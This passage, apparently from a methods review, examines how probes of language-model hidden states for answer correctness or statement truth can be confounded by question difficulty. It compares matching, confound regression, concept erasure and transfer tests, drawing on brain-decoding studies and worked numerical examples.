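In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin looked for a signal in the early reasoning of Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. Kirin trained a linear probe on hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and tested it only on responses that had not yet stated an answer.

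The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But predicting from the number of proof steps and the prompt length, without any hidden states, gave an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions with longer proofs and fixed the analysis in advance. This time the baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no real improvement.

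The matched comparison gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so 52% of the time. The pairs came from only 43 questions, but a larger analysis of 237 pairs gave 71%.

Question difficulty can't explain this result, but the probe may have detected how soon an answer was coming. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer arrived before the right one. The probe was right 76% of the time in those pairs, but only 52% of the time in the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, and suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer. The signal was also visible in the text, where a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the 73 pairs.

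Kirin couldn't establish the effect elsewhere. On GSM8K the probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include chance, but they also include accuracies high enough to be useful.

A signal that distinguishes attempts at the same question after 48 tokens is still a forecast. By then, one attempt may have started on a promising proof and another on a poor one, so their chances of success already differ. Like a probe applied before the response begins, a probe at this point can detect how difficult the remaining work is, but not whether the answer is true, because there is no answer yet.

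### Hallucination detectors on finished answers

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) tested three detectors that read hidden states from the finished answer. HARP uses part of the last layer's hidden state at each token. ACT-ViT applies a small neural network to many layers and tokens together. LOTUS, the paper's own method, condenses nine middle layers into 896 numbers before classifying the answer.

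The table gives each detector's pooled AUROC followed by its within-question AUROC. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA-GP supplies a passage containing the answer.

| Model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.678 | 0.854 / 0.785 | 0.878 / 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 / 0.827 | 0.828 / 0.819 | 0.879 / 0.881 |
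| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 / 0.678 | 0.891 / 0.835 | 0.892 / 0.827 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.805 | 0.825 / 0.813 |

On TruthfulQA every detector scored lower within questions, with HARP dropping by about 0.10 to 0.12. On TyDiQA-GP the two scores were close. All the within-question scores are well above 0.5, so these detectors pick up something that differs between answers to the same question.

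Sharma and colleagues' probes may do better than Xi and colleagues' probe partly because they read the answer itself. Sharma and colleagues also trained them only on questions that the model got right at least once, which would have made difficulty less useful during training.

These scores are weaker evidence that the detectors recognise truth. Sharma and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its wording closely matched a reference answer or if a language-similarity model rated the two similar enough. A true answer with unusual phrasing could fail both tests, so a detector might score well by recognising phrasing typical of reference answers. Running a text-only reader on the same pairs would show how well the wording alone predicts the label.

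The study also shows why training and test data should not share questions. With ten answers per question, a random 75/25 split of the answers puts about 94% of questions in both sets. A detector can then learn which questions usually get wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on the question set NQ-Open, HARP scored 0.810 with such a split and 0.677 when Sharma and colleagues split the data by question.

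### True and false statements about the same subject

For a statement-truth probe, researchers can write the matched items themselves, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Lima is the capital of Chile". Both statements are about Lima, so a probe can't separate them by how famous the subject is.

The countries still differ, though. If true statements mostly mention well-known countries and false ones mostly mention obscure ones, the probe can use that difference instead. Adding "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and "Santiago is the capital of Peru" solves this. Each city and each country now appears in one true and one false statement, so no single name predicts the label.

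True and false statements that use the same names can still differ in how familiar the pairings are. "Lima" and "Peru" occur together in far more texts than "Lima" and "Chile", so a probe could detect a familiar pairing rather than truth. Including false statements that people often repeat and true ones that they rarely mention would help separate familiarity from truth.

Difficulty can also vary within a pair. Most people would reject "Lima is the capital of Mongolia" more easily than "Lima is the capital of Chile", so the choice of wrong country affects how hard the false statement is. And a model that tends to accept whatever it reads will judge true statements correctly more often than false ones, even though both test the same facts. Researchers should therefore measure the model's success rate on both members of each pair.

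Negating a true statement makes it false while keeping nearly all the words the same, as in "Lima is not the capital of Peru". But if every false statement contains "not", a probe can tell true from false just by detecting that word or the extra processing it requires. The dataset also needs true statements with negation, such as "Lima is not the capital of Chile", and false statements without it.

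### When counterbalancing pushes accuracy below chance

Counterbalanced data can give misleading results if cross-validation breaks the balance. For example, a probe that detects only which names are present scores 0% on the four statements about Lima and Santiago if each is held out in turn and the probe is trained on the other three. When "Lima is the capital of Peru" is held out, "Lima" and "Peru" each appear in the training data only in a false statement, so the probe labels the held-out statement false. It mislabels the other three statements for the same reason. Keeping all four statements in the same fold (one of the parts into which cross-validation divides the data) prevents this.

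The same thing happened in the earlier four-run example from Görgen and colleagues, where holding out one run unbalanced the order of the trials. In real data the effect is usually smaller and may hide a genuine signal instead of producing a very low score.

A difficulty estimate can have the same flaw. Bulut describes estimating a question's difficulty for each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts. Suppose the model gets nine out of ten attempts right. Each right attempt then gets a score of 8/9, because one of the other nine attempts is wrong, and the wrong attempt gets 9/9. The wrong attempt has the highest score, so the within-question AUROC is 0 instead of the expected 0.5.

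The earlier advice to run the main analysis, unchanged, on reaction times is one part of a general safeguard that Görgen and colleagues call the Same Analysis Approach. Researchers also run the analysis, including its cross-validation, on two other kinds of input:

- variables from the experimental design, such as the condition, run number or trial order
- random numbers that contain no effect

Each test has an expected result. In the example with four runs, decoding accuracy should be 100% for the condition itself and 50% for run number, and it is. Accuracy for trial order should also be 50% but is 0%, which reveals the problem before anyone is scanned.

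The approach can also test a proposed solution. If the researchers choose the order at random for each run, accuracy averages 50% over many experiments, but three-eighths of the experiments give 0%, half give 75%, and one-eighth give 100%. Holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, gives 50% in every experiment.

Running an analysis on random numbers can reveal problems that no design variable would suggest. In a dataset from 17 people who pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times, a classifier found information about the button across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, which is too early for the blood response. Görgen and colleagues then ran the analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, and 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%. This happened because averages over three trials vary more than averages over 12, and even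 a linear classifier can exploit the difference. With equal numbers of trials, the rate fell to 5.4%.

Probe researchers could make the same mistake by averaging hidden states over all the tokens in an answer. If wrong answers are longer, their averages may vary less, and a probe might separate them from right answers for that reason alone. Researchers could test for this by replacing the hidden states with random vectors while keeping the real answer lengths, labels and folds. They can also run the probe's full analysis on answer length, subject names or a difficulty score instead of hidden states.

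### What matching costs

Matching within questions discards every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If the success rate on a question is p and the model makes r attempts, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − p^r − (1 − p)^r

The chance that ten attempts at a question include both successes and failures is almost 100% at a success rate of 50%, but 40% at 95% and 10% at 99%. Zhou and colleagues could use 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. In the three main collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, 22% to 28% of the combinations of model and task had mixed outcomes.

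The remaining questions are therefore unusual, because the model gives both right and wrong answers to them. Its errors on these questions may be slips or unlucky guesses. If a model repeats the same misconception in every attempt, it gives no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. A probe that does well on matched pairs may still miss such errors, which are often the ones users most need to detect. Researchers can sample more answers to find a rare right one, but an answer the model gives once in a hundred attempts may differ from its usual answers in ways other than being right.

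Matched answers still differ in length, wording, and how quickly they reach a conclusion, as Kirin's timing result shows. Researchers can check how often the right answer in a pair is the shorter one, or keep only pairs whose answers are similar in length, although discarding the rest shrinks the sample and can introduce other biases. If they are free to rewrite a text, they can change only its length or wording and see whether the probe's score changes.

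## Regression: subtracting difficulty from the data

Matching controls for difficulty by discarding items. Confound regression keeps every item and changes the features instead, where a feature is one voxel or one entry of a hidden state. Researchers estimate how each feature varies with difficulty and subtract that part before training the decoder. With cross-validation, the procedure is:

1. Set one fold aside for testing.
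2. In the remaining folds, fit a straight line that predicts each feature x from the difficulty score d: x ≈ a + b·d.
3. In every fold, including the test fold, replace the feature with the part that the line does not predict: x − (a + b·d). Each item's own difficulty score goes into the formula, but a and b come only from the training folds.
4. Train the decoder on the corrected training folds and test it on the corrected test fold.
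5. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.

In the training folds, the corrected features no longer correlate with the difficulty score. Neither does any weighted sum of them, including a linear probe's score.

In ordinary regression, adding the difficulty score as a predictor controls for difficulty, because each coefficient shows what one predictor contributes with the others held fixed. Adding the score to a decoder as an extra feature does not, because decoding studies report accuracy rather than coefficients. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte point out in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that adding the confound can only improve the fit, and that the resulting accuracy still mixes information from the confound with information from the other features.

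### Decoding gender without brain size

Snoek and colleagues tested several controls by decoding gender from structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men have larger brains on average, so a decoder can predict gender from overall size without detecting a difference in any particular region. Decoding from brain size alone scored about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. Decoding from the scans with no control scored up to 0.85.

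The researchers first discarded participants until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly, which removed 46% of the participants from the grey-matter analysis and 40% from the white-matter analysis. Many of the scores rose when they should have fallen.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a feature goes up by 1 for a true statement and down by 1 for a false one, and also up by 1 for a hard statement and down by 1 for an easy one. Most of the true statements are easy:

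| Statements | Feature | Number before balancing | Number after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, easy | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| True, hard | +2 | 10 | 10 |
| False, easy | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| False, hard | 0 | 40 | 10 |

A decoder can classify the statements at +2 and −2 but does no better than chance on those at 0. Balancing raises its accuracy from 60% to 75% because all 60 discarded statements were ones it couldn't classify. Snoek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated dataset that they chose because it showed the effect most clearly. Accuracy rose from 59% to 80%, and the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded items but only 20% of the others.

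They call this a bias, but whether it is one depends on the question. In the example, 75% is the right figure for a population in which truth and difficulty are unrelated, but too high for the original population. Snoek and colleagues considered whether the confound had been masking a real signal, and concluded that it hadn't because the decoder did so badly on the discarded items. But the invented example has both a masked signal and poor performance on the discarded items, so such poor performance can't rule out a masked signal. Their 2018 preprint also criticises matching before data collection, while the abstract of the published article criticises only discarding data afterwards.

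Next they kept everyone and subtracted brain size with a single regression on the whole dataset. The scores fell below chance in every white-matter analysis and some of the grey-matter ones.

The reason is easiest to see when the confound is identical to the label. The regression then subtracts each label's average, so the corrected readings for each label average zero over the whole dataset. If label A's readings happen to average +1 in the three quarters of the data used for training, they must average −3 in the remaining quarter. The decoder learns that high readings mean A, but A's readings are low in the test data. A weaker confound has a weaker effect, but the effect grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the label, accuracy was 0%.

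Todd and colleagues also ran their regression on the whole dataset, so Snoek and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why rule decoding disappeared in Todd's study.

When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression only on the training folds, accuracy on pure noise returned to 50%. The score for gender was about 0.70, so the scans contain information about gender beyond overall brain size, though less than the uncorrected score of 0.85 suggested.

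Fold-by-fold regression can still go wrong. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* applied it to head movement when predicting age from the brain activity of 9,302 people. The average error was 8.2 years after the correction, compared with 7.1 years when the researchers shuffled the ages. This probably happened because the regression removed variance that age and movement share.

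The same study proposes leaving the features unchanged and choosing a test set in which the target and the confound are unrelated. Age prediction then had an average error of 5.1 years, against 7.3 with shuffled ages. Probe researchers could similarly choose test statements whose truth is unrelated to their difficulty. A probe that failed on them must have relied on difficulty. The hidden states might still encode truth, because the training data would still have the confound and the probe may have learned difficulty as the easier signal.

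### What a straight line misses

More et al. (2020), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, decoded sex from resting brain activity, with brain size and age as confounds. Regression removed the linear confounding whether they fitted it on the whole dataset or within each cross-validation fold, but the second method gave better estimates of performance on new data. The four procedures they tried had mixed results when the dataset or the confound's distribution changed between training and testing.

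A linear regression removes only what a straight line can predict. Suppose one entry of a hidden state is +1 or −1 for easy questions and +3 or −3 for hard ones. Its average is zero in both groups, so the regression subtracts nothing. A neural-network probe could still tell the groups apart by the size of the number. Researchers can fit a curve instead, but *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* warns that a very flexible curve also fits chance patterns and can remove part of the signal of interest.

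Dinga and colleagues made a related point in 2020. According to Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, they found that regression may not remove all the confounding information when features are not normally distributed. They also proposed a method that works on the model's predictions and asks how much of the target these explain that the confound cannot. For a probe, this means collecting its scores on held-out items and comparing two regressions:

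gain = R²(target from difficulty and probe score) − R²(target from difficulty alone)

R² is the share of the target's variance that a regression explains. If difficulty correlates with the target at 0.6, difficulty alone explains 0.36 of the variance. A perfect probe would then have a gain of 0.64, and a probe that only reproduced the difficulty score would have a gain of zero. The method also avoids the problem of a correction that adds information, because it leaves the hidden states unchanged.

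### When removal adds information

Confound regression uses each item's own confound value to correct its features, and a decoder can sometimes recover that value from the result. Take a feature that is 1 if a question mentions a year and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 50% of easy questions and 52% of hard ones mention a year. The regression subtracts 0.50 from the easy questions and 0.52 from the hard ones:

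| | No year | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard | −0.52 | 0.48 |

The original feature carried almost no information about difficulty, but each of the four new values occurs in only one group. A linear decoder can't use this, because it has only one threshold and the groups alternate along the number line. A decision tree, which applies several thresholds in turn, can identify every hard question.

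Hamdan and colleagues call this confound leakage. In their most extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound, so successful removal should have left nothing to predict. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 before the correction and 0.98 after, although the median correlation between the original and corrected features was 0.99. When they shuffled each feature across customers, which destroys any real relation to the target, the tree's AUROC was 0.48 before correction and 0.99 after.

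Across ten benchmark datasets, the same correction improved predictions on five to eight, depending on the nonlinear method. Linear models got worse, as expected. Leakage also occurred with weaker and more realistic confounds. In a dataset of 126 people, half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a nonlinear model predicted the diagnosis from speech with an AUROC of 0.71. When the researchers regressed out depression scores, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, the AUROC rose to 0.91. It was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features.

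*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) notes that the problem gets worse with more features and with a stronger link between confound and target. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a case with both, in which predictions were slightly better with confound removal than without it, and attributes the improvement to leakage.

Most probes in this literature are linear, so leakage is probably uncommon. A neural-network probe like the one Seo and colleagues used would be at greater risk, since hidden states have thousands of entries and difficulty is often strongly related to correctness. Researchers can check for leakage by shuffling each feature across items and then running the correction and the probe. A score above chance shows that leakage is possible, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out, because this check missed the leakage in one of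 Hamdan and colleagues' simulations.

### What imperfect measurement leaves behind

Even with a linear probe and correct cross-validation, how well regression removes difficulty depends on how well researchers can measure it. Two cases show the best regression can do and how measurement error changes the result. In both, the target and difficulty each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

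First, suppose that researchers measure difficulty perfectly and that a feature is an exact copy of the target. The regression subtracts 0.6·d from it. The variance that remains is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

so the correction has removed 36% of the target's variance from the feature. The corrected feature's correlation with the target is 0.64/√0.64 = 0.8, down from 1. This loss is unavoidable, because data in which truth and difficulty go together cannot show which of them is responsible for the part they share.

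In the second case the feature is an exact copy of difficulty and contains nothing else about the target. Researchers measure difficulty with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance in their scores is real and the rest is random error. True difficulty and the scores then correlate at √0.7. The regression removes 70% of the feature's variance and leaves 30%. Its covariance with the target falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the correlation that remains is

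0.18 / √0.3 ≈ 0.33

In general, the remaining correlation is r·√(1 − reliability), where r is the correlation between target and difficulty. A researcher who saw 0.33 after "controlling for difficulty" might conclude that the feature encodes truth, even though it encodes only difficulty.

For a model's own success rate, the reliability depends on how many answers researchers sample per question. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reliability with k attempts is k/(k + 2):

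| Attempts per question | Reliability | Correlation left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

With five attempts, the number Lugoloobi and colleagues used for GPT-OSS-20B, more than half of the original correlation would remain. Using human ratings instead could be worse. If they correlated at 0.65 with the model's own difficulty and had no other link to the target, a correlation of 0.46 would remain.

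Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33 (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings.

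More data makes this kind of false positive more likely, because the correlation that the faulty control leaves behind is easier to detect in a larger sample. Probe researchers are particularly at risk, since they can easily run a model on tens of thousands of questions. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that take reliability into account. Researchers can easily estimate reliability for a language model by splitting the attempts at each question into two halves and checking how well the two success rates agree.

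### Erasing difficulty from hidden states

Language-model researchers have methods that remove a concept from a hidden state without needing to know the concept's value for each new item. An early one, null-space projection, trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's weights, and repeats these steps until a new linear probe can no longer predict the concept.

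Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the probe's weights may not reflect the concept alone. They consider a hidden state with separate entries for the concept and for the main task, in which the concept's entries are enough to classify every item correctly. They prove that the probe will still give the task entries some weight if those entries happen to separate the items closest to the boundary, because training maximises the gap between the two classes and the task entries can widen it.

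Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two entries, truth and difficulty, and that a difficulty probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two true statements, one hard and one easy, have the hidden states (1, 2) and (1, −2). The projection changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). It has mixed difficulty into the entry for truth, so the hard statement now looks false and the easy one looks more true than before.

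In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the projection removed more task information as the correlation between the concept and the task increased, until the task classifier performed no better than chance. A drop in performance after such a projection is therefore weak evidence that the model was using the concept.

Later work replaced the trained classifier with a direct calculation. Belrose and colleagues introduced the best-known version, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), in 2023. For a single difficulty score, it finds the weighted sum of the hidden state's entries that best predicts difficulty. It then runs confound regression with this prediction, d̂, in place of the measured score:

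h_clean = h − c · (d̂ − mean of d̂) / Var(d̂)

Here c lists each entry's covariance with difficulty. After this step, no linear probe can predict the difficulty score on the same data better than always guessing the average.

Erasure and confound regression fail in opposite ways. Random error in the difficulty scores does little harm to LEACE if there are enough data, because d̂ comes from the hidden state. In the second case above, LEACE would completely remove the feature that copies difficulty, whereas regression left a correlation of 0.33. But in the first case, the only feature copies the target, so the target is the best predictor of difficulty. LEACE would erase it entirely, whereas regression left a correlation of 0.8. If the hidden state holds truth and difficulty separately, LEACE removes the same 36% of truth's variance as regression. To tell which case applies, researchers need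 inputs edited to change only truth or only difficulty.

### Removing confidence does not remove difficulty

Some researchers control for a model's confidence instead, to see whether its hidden states reveal errors that its outputs do not. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) trained linear probes to predict whether three models had correctly answered numerical questions about companies' financial filings. Each model gave one main answer per question and then eight more, and Wang counted the main answer as confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, the probe's score still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38 after Wang linearly removed every measure of confidence.

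This may be evidence that the probe detects something about the answer, but Wang also trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table compares both probes' AUROCs on FinQA with that of the best single measure from the model's outputs, such as the probability of its tokens or its own judgement of its answer.

| Model and answers | Best output measure | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
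|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, confident | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsure | 0.669 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsure | 0.680 | 0.640 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsure | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.715 |

Among confident answers, the probe applied before the answer had about 70% to 99% of the other probe's lead over the output measures. Since a probe at that point can detect only the model's chance of success, difficulty can account for most of what remains after controlling for confidence. Some of it may not depend on what the model has learned, since a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B reached about 0.63 in a pilot test.

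Wang does not discuss difficulty, but the formula Y = p + (Y − p) suggests why this control fails. If the model gives the same answer nine times, its success rate p is probably close to 0 or 1, so correctness is almost the same as difficulty for the model. Selecting confident answers holds confidence fixed but leaves a probe little to detect except difficulty.

The results for unsure answers fit this explanation. When the model is unsure, its answers vary, so Y − p can be large. Reading the answer improved the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.10 among unsure answers, compared with 0.04 or less among confident ones. The smaller question set, TAT-QA, did not show this pattern, though its confident groups contained only 44 to 74 wrong answers each.

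### Predicting the hidden state from several features

All these methods start by choosing one variable to remove. An encoding probe, the reverse method that Ivanova and colleagues described, instead predicts the hidden state from several variables at once. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fit a linear regression with all the variables and measure the share of the hidden state's variance that it fails to explain:

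U = 1 − R²

They then leave out one group of variables and refit the regression. The rise in U measures how much that group explains beyond all the other groups.

Regression can give very different results from an ordinary probe. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet the phonetic variables explained more of the variance in the hidden states than the speaker's identity did. In a version that Shen and colleagues trained to recognise speakers, probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, although the phonetic variables explained almost none of the variance there.

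An encoding probe could include truth, difficulty, length and subject area together and show whether truth explains anything the others do not. Shen and colleagues did not include difficulty, and they tested only wav2vec2 and BERT, an older text model. A single difficulty score would also be at a disadvantage against a long list of numbers describing the words, because richer features tend to fit better.

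Measurement error affects this method too. In the earlier example of a feature that copies difficulty, difficulty scores with a reliability of 0.7 would explain 70% of the feature's variance. Adding truth would raise this to about 74%, so truth would seem to contribute 4% even though the feature carries only difficulty. Separately, a direction that accounts for very little of the variance could still determine the answer.

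### When subtraction is the wrong correction

Snoek and colleagues point out that whether a variable is a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know. For a correctness probe, difficulty is part of the target. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the easy/hard distinction correlates with correctness at 0.8, so subtracting it removes 64% of the variance in correctness. The remaining variance can show whether a probe detects errors in particular answers, but not whether the model represents its own chance of success, because the correction has removed the variation in that chance.

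Subtraction also removes a real effect when difficulty is a mediator. If false statements require more processing because they conflict with what a model has learned, and a hidden state reflects only this extra processing, the correction would remove everything in that state related to truth.

Regressing out a measure of difficulty that depends on the hidden state can even create a correlation between a feature and truth. Suppose that a feature x is independent of truth t, that both have variance 1, and that the length of the model's reasoning is x + t. Regressing x on length leaves a residual of (x − t)/2, which correlates with truth at −0.71. A probe could give this residual a negative weight and appear to have found a strong truth signal. Statisticians call a variable like length a collider, because the feature and truth both influence it.

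Regressing out people's difficulty ratings avoids this problem, because the model's hidden states cannot affect the ratings, but it leaves more of the model's own difficulty in the data.

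## Transfer: training at one difficulty and testing at another

Unlike regression, cross-condition generalization doesn't need a difficulty score for every item, only two sets of items that differ in some respect. Researchers train a decoder on one set and test it on the other without refitting it. If the decoder relied on something peculiar to the first set, its performance should fall on the second.

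### Cross-classification in the brain

Brain-imaging researchers call this test multivariate cross-classification. In *Multivariate cross-classification*, Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) describe it as a way to learn whether a brain region represents information in a form that carries over between mental contexts. According to *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing*, researchers take success to mean that the brain's patterns stay similar despite the differences between the two conditions.

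Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, turned the idea into a score for recordings from monkeys' neurons. To calculate this score, the cross-condition generalization performance, they train a linear decoder on some conditions, test it on the others, and average over the ways of choosing which to hold out. With true and false statements that are either easy or hard, there are four ways to train on one true and one false condition:

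| Train on | Test on | Score if the decoder reads only easy/hard |
|---|---|---|
| True easy, false easy | True hard, false hard | 0.5 |
| True hard, false hard | True easy, false easy | 0.5 |
| True easy, false hard | True hard, false easy | 0 |
| True hard, false easy | True easy, false hard | 0 |

A decoder that reads truth scores 1 on every split, while one that reads only difficulty averages 0.25. The bottom two rows show that the second decoder relies on difficulty, because they reverse the link between difficulty and truth. Many transfer tests use only splits like those in the top two rows.

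*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* used cross-classification on the rules described earlier. Thirty-two people pressed one of four buttons to report which of four lines was shortest or which of four tones was highest. The same two rules for assigning buttons to positions were used for lines and tones. Accuracy in the multiple demand network was about 58% within each sense, but a classifier trained on the visual rules and tested on the auditory ones scored 48.4%, and the reverse gave 51.1%. A classifier for finger position in motor cortex did transfer between the senses, so the method could detect transfer.

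Accuracy can miss transfer if all the readings shift between conditions, because the classifier's threshold is then in the wrong place. The researchers therefore also checked AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It was 0.55 from visual to auditory and 0.52 from auditory to visual. They judged these results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and counted values below 1/3 as evidence for no effect. The Bayes factor from auditory to visual was 0.11, which met that standard, but the one from visual to auditory was 0.42, which did not.

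If someone found the same rule harder with both lines and tones, a classifier that relied on difficulty should have transferred between the two senses. The failure to transfer therefore suggests that a difficulty confound common to both senses did not produce the decoding within each one.

The researchers conclude that the network encodes the same rule in a different pattern for each sense. But the classifiers may instead have decoded the cue that told people which rule to use, which was a word on auditory trials and a symbol on visual ones. Each rule had two cues per sense, and a classifier trained on one set of cues did not work reliably on the other. The researchers doubt that cues explain all the decoding, because the cue came a couple of seconds before the activity they analysed, and the check used only half the usual training data. Still, the failure to transfer between senses does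 not by itself show whether the network encodes the rule in two patterns or the classifiers never decoded the rule.

### What a transfer score can mean

Suppose we train a probe on easy statements and test it on hard ones. The table gives four invented cases in which the hidden state is one or two numbers.

| What the hidden state encodes | True, easy | False, easy | True, hard | False, hard | AUROC on hard set |
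|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty; false is harder in both sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty; false is harder in the easy set only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Truth, in one form | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth, in a different form in each set | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |

When the confound reverses, the probe gets nearly every comparison wrong. It has learned that low numbers mean "true", but in the hard set the false statements have the lower numbers. An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because a probe can be this consistently wrong only if it detects a real difference between the true and false statements.

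If false statements are harder than true ones in both the training and test sets, a probe that detects only difficulty gets the same perfect transfer score as we would expect if the hidden state encoded truth in the same form in both sets. Transfer can therefore rule out only confounds whose link with the target changes between the sets.

A brain study shows how a transfer test might fail to rule out a confound shared by the training and test data. In *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, participants judged whether descriptions applied to different people. A classifier trained to tell "Mother" from "Queen" could also tell "Present Self" from "Past Self". The words look nothing alike, so their appearance can't explain the result, and the researchers attribute it to social distance. But people may also find it easier to judge their mother than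 the Queen, and their present self than their past self, in which case a classifier that detected ease would transfer too.

When the hidden state encodes truth in a different form for each set, a probe trained on easy statements fails on hard ones because it uses only the first number, which is 0 for every hard statement. The hidden state still contains the information the probe needs, and training on both sets would fix the failure, because adding the two numbers separates true from false in each set. Joint training can't help when a single confound reverses, since its weight would have to be negative in one set and positive in the other. Success after joint training also does not prove that the probe detects truth, because the two numbers could be separate confounds, one for each set.

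For correctness probes, this test has a more basic limit. A higher success rate always means more right answers, so the link between the model's own difficulty and correctness can't reverse. Suppose the easy set has two questions with success rates of 90% and 60%, the hard set has two with 40% and 10%, and the model attempts each question equally often. A probe that reads only the success rate has an AUROC of 0.70 on both sets, so training it on easy questions and testing it on hard ones would show no drop. Human difficulty is different, because researchers can collect questions that people find hard but the model finds easy.

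### Negation and the universal truth direction

Researchers have used transfer tests mainly to find out whether language models have a single direction for truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural-network probes to separate true from false statements and found that the probes worked on new topics. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that a linear direction for truth carries over between topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements.

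Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. In simplified form,

h = t·g + t·s·q

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. For statements about cities, t·s is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So q can encode whether the city and country match rather than whether the sentence is true.

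With only affirmative statements, g and q always appear together, so a probe trained on them learns roughly w = g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement is

score = t·(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is larger than q, does no better than chance if they are equal, and gets the answers backwards if q is larger.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the last of these in early layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed,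 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the negation-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes only a stage in the model's processing.

The early probes were probably detecting whether the city and country matched, before the model had processed "not". They were not detecting truth, even though they had passed the usual test on held-out statements. Negation adds a processing step, but general difficulty can't explain an AUROC of 0, because making every statement harder would not by itself reverse the ranking of true and false statements.

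### Adding steps to the task

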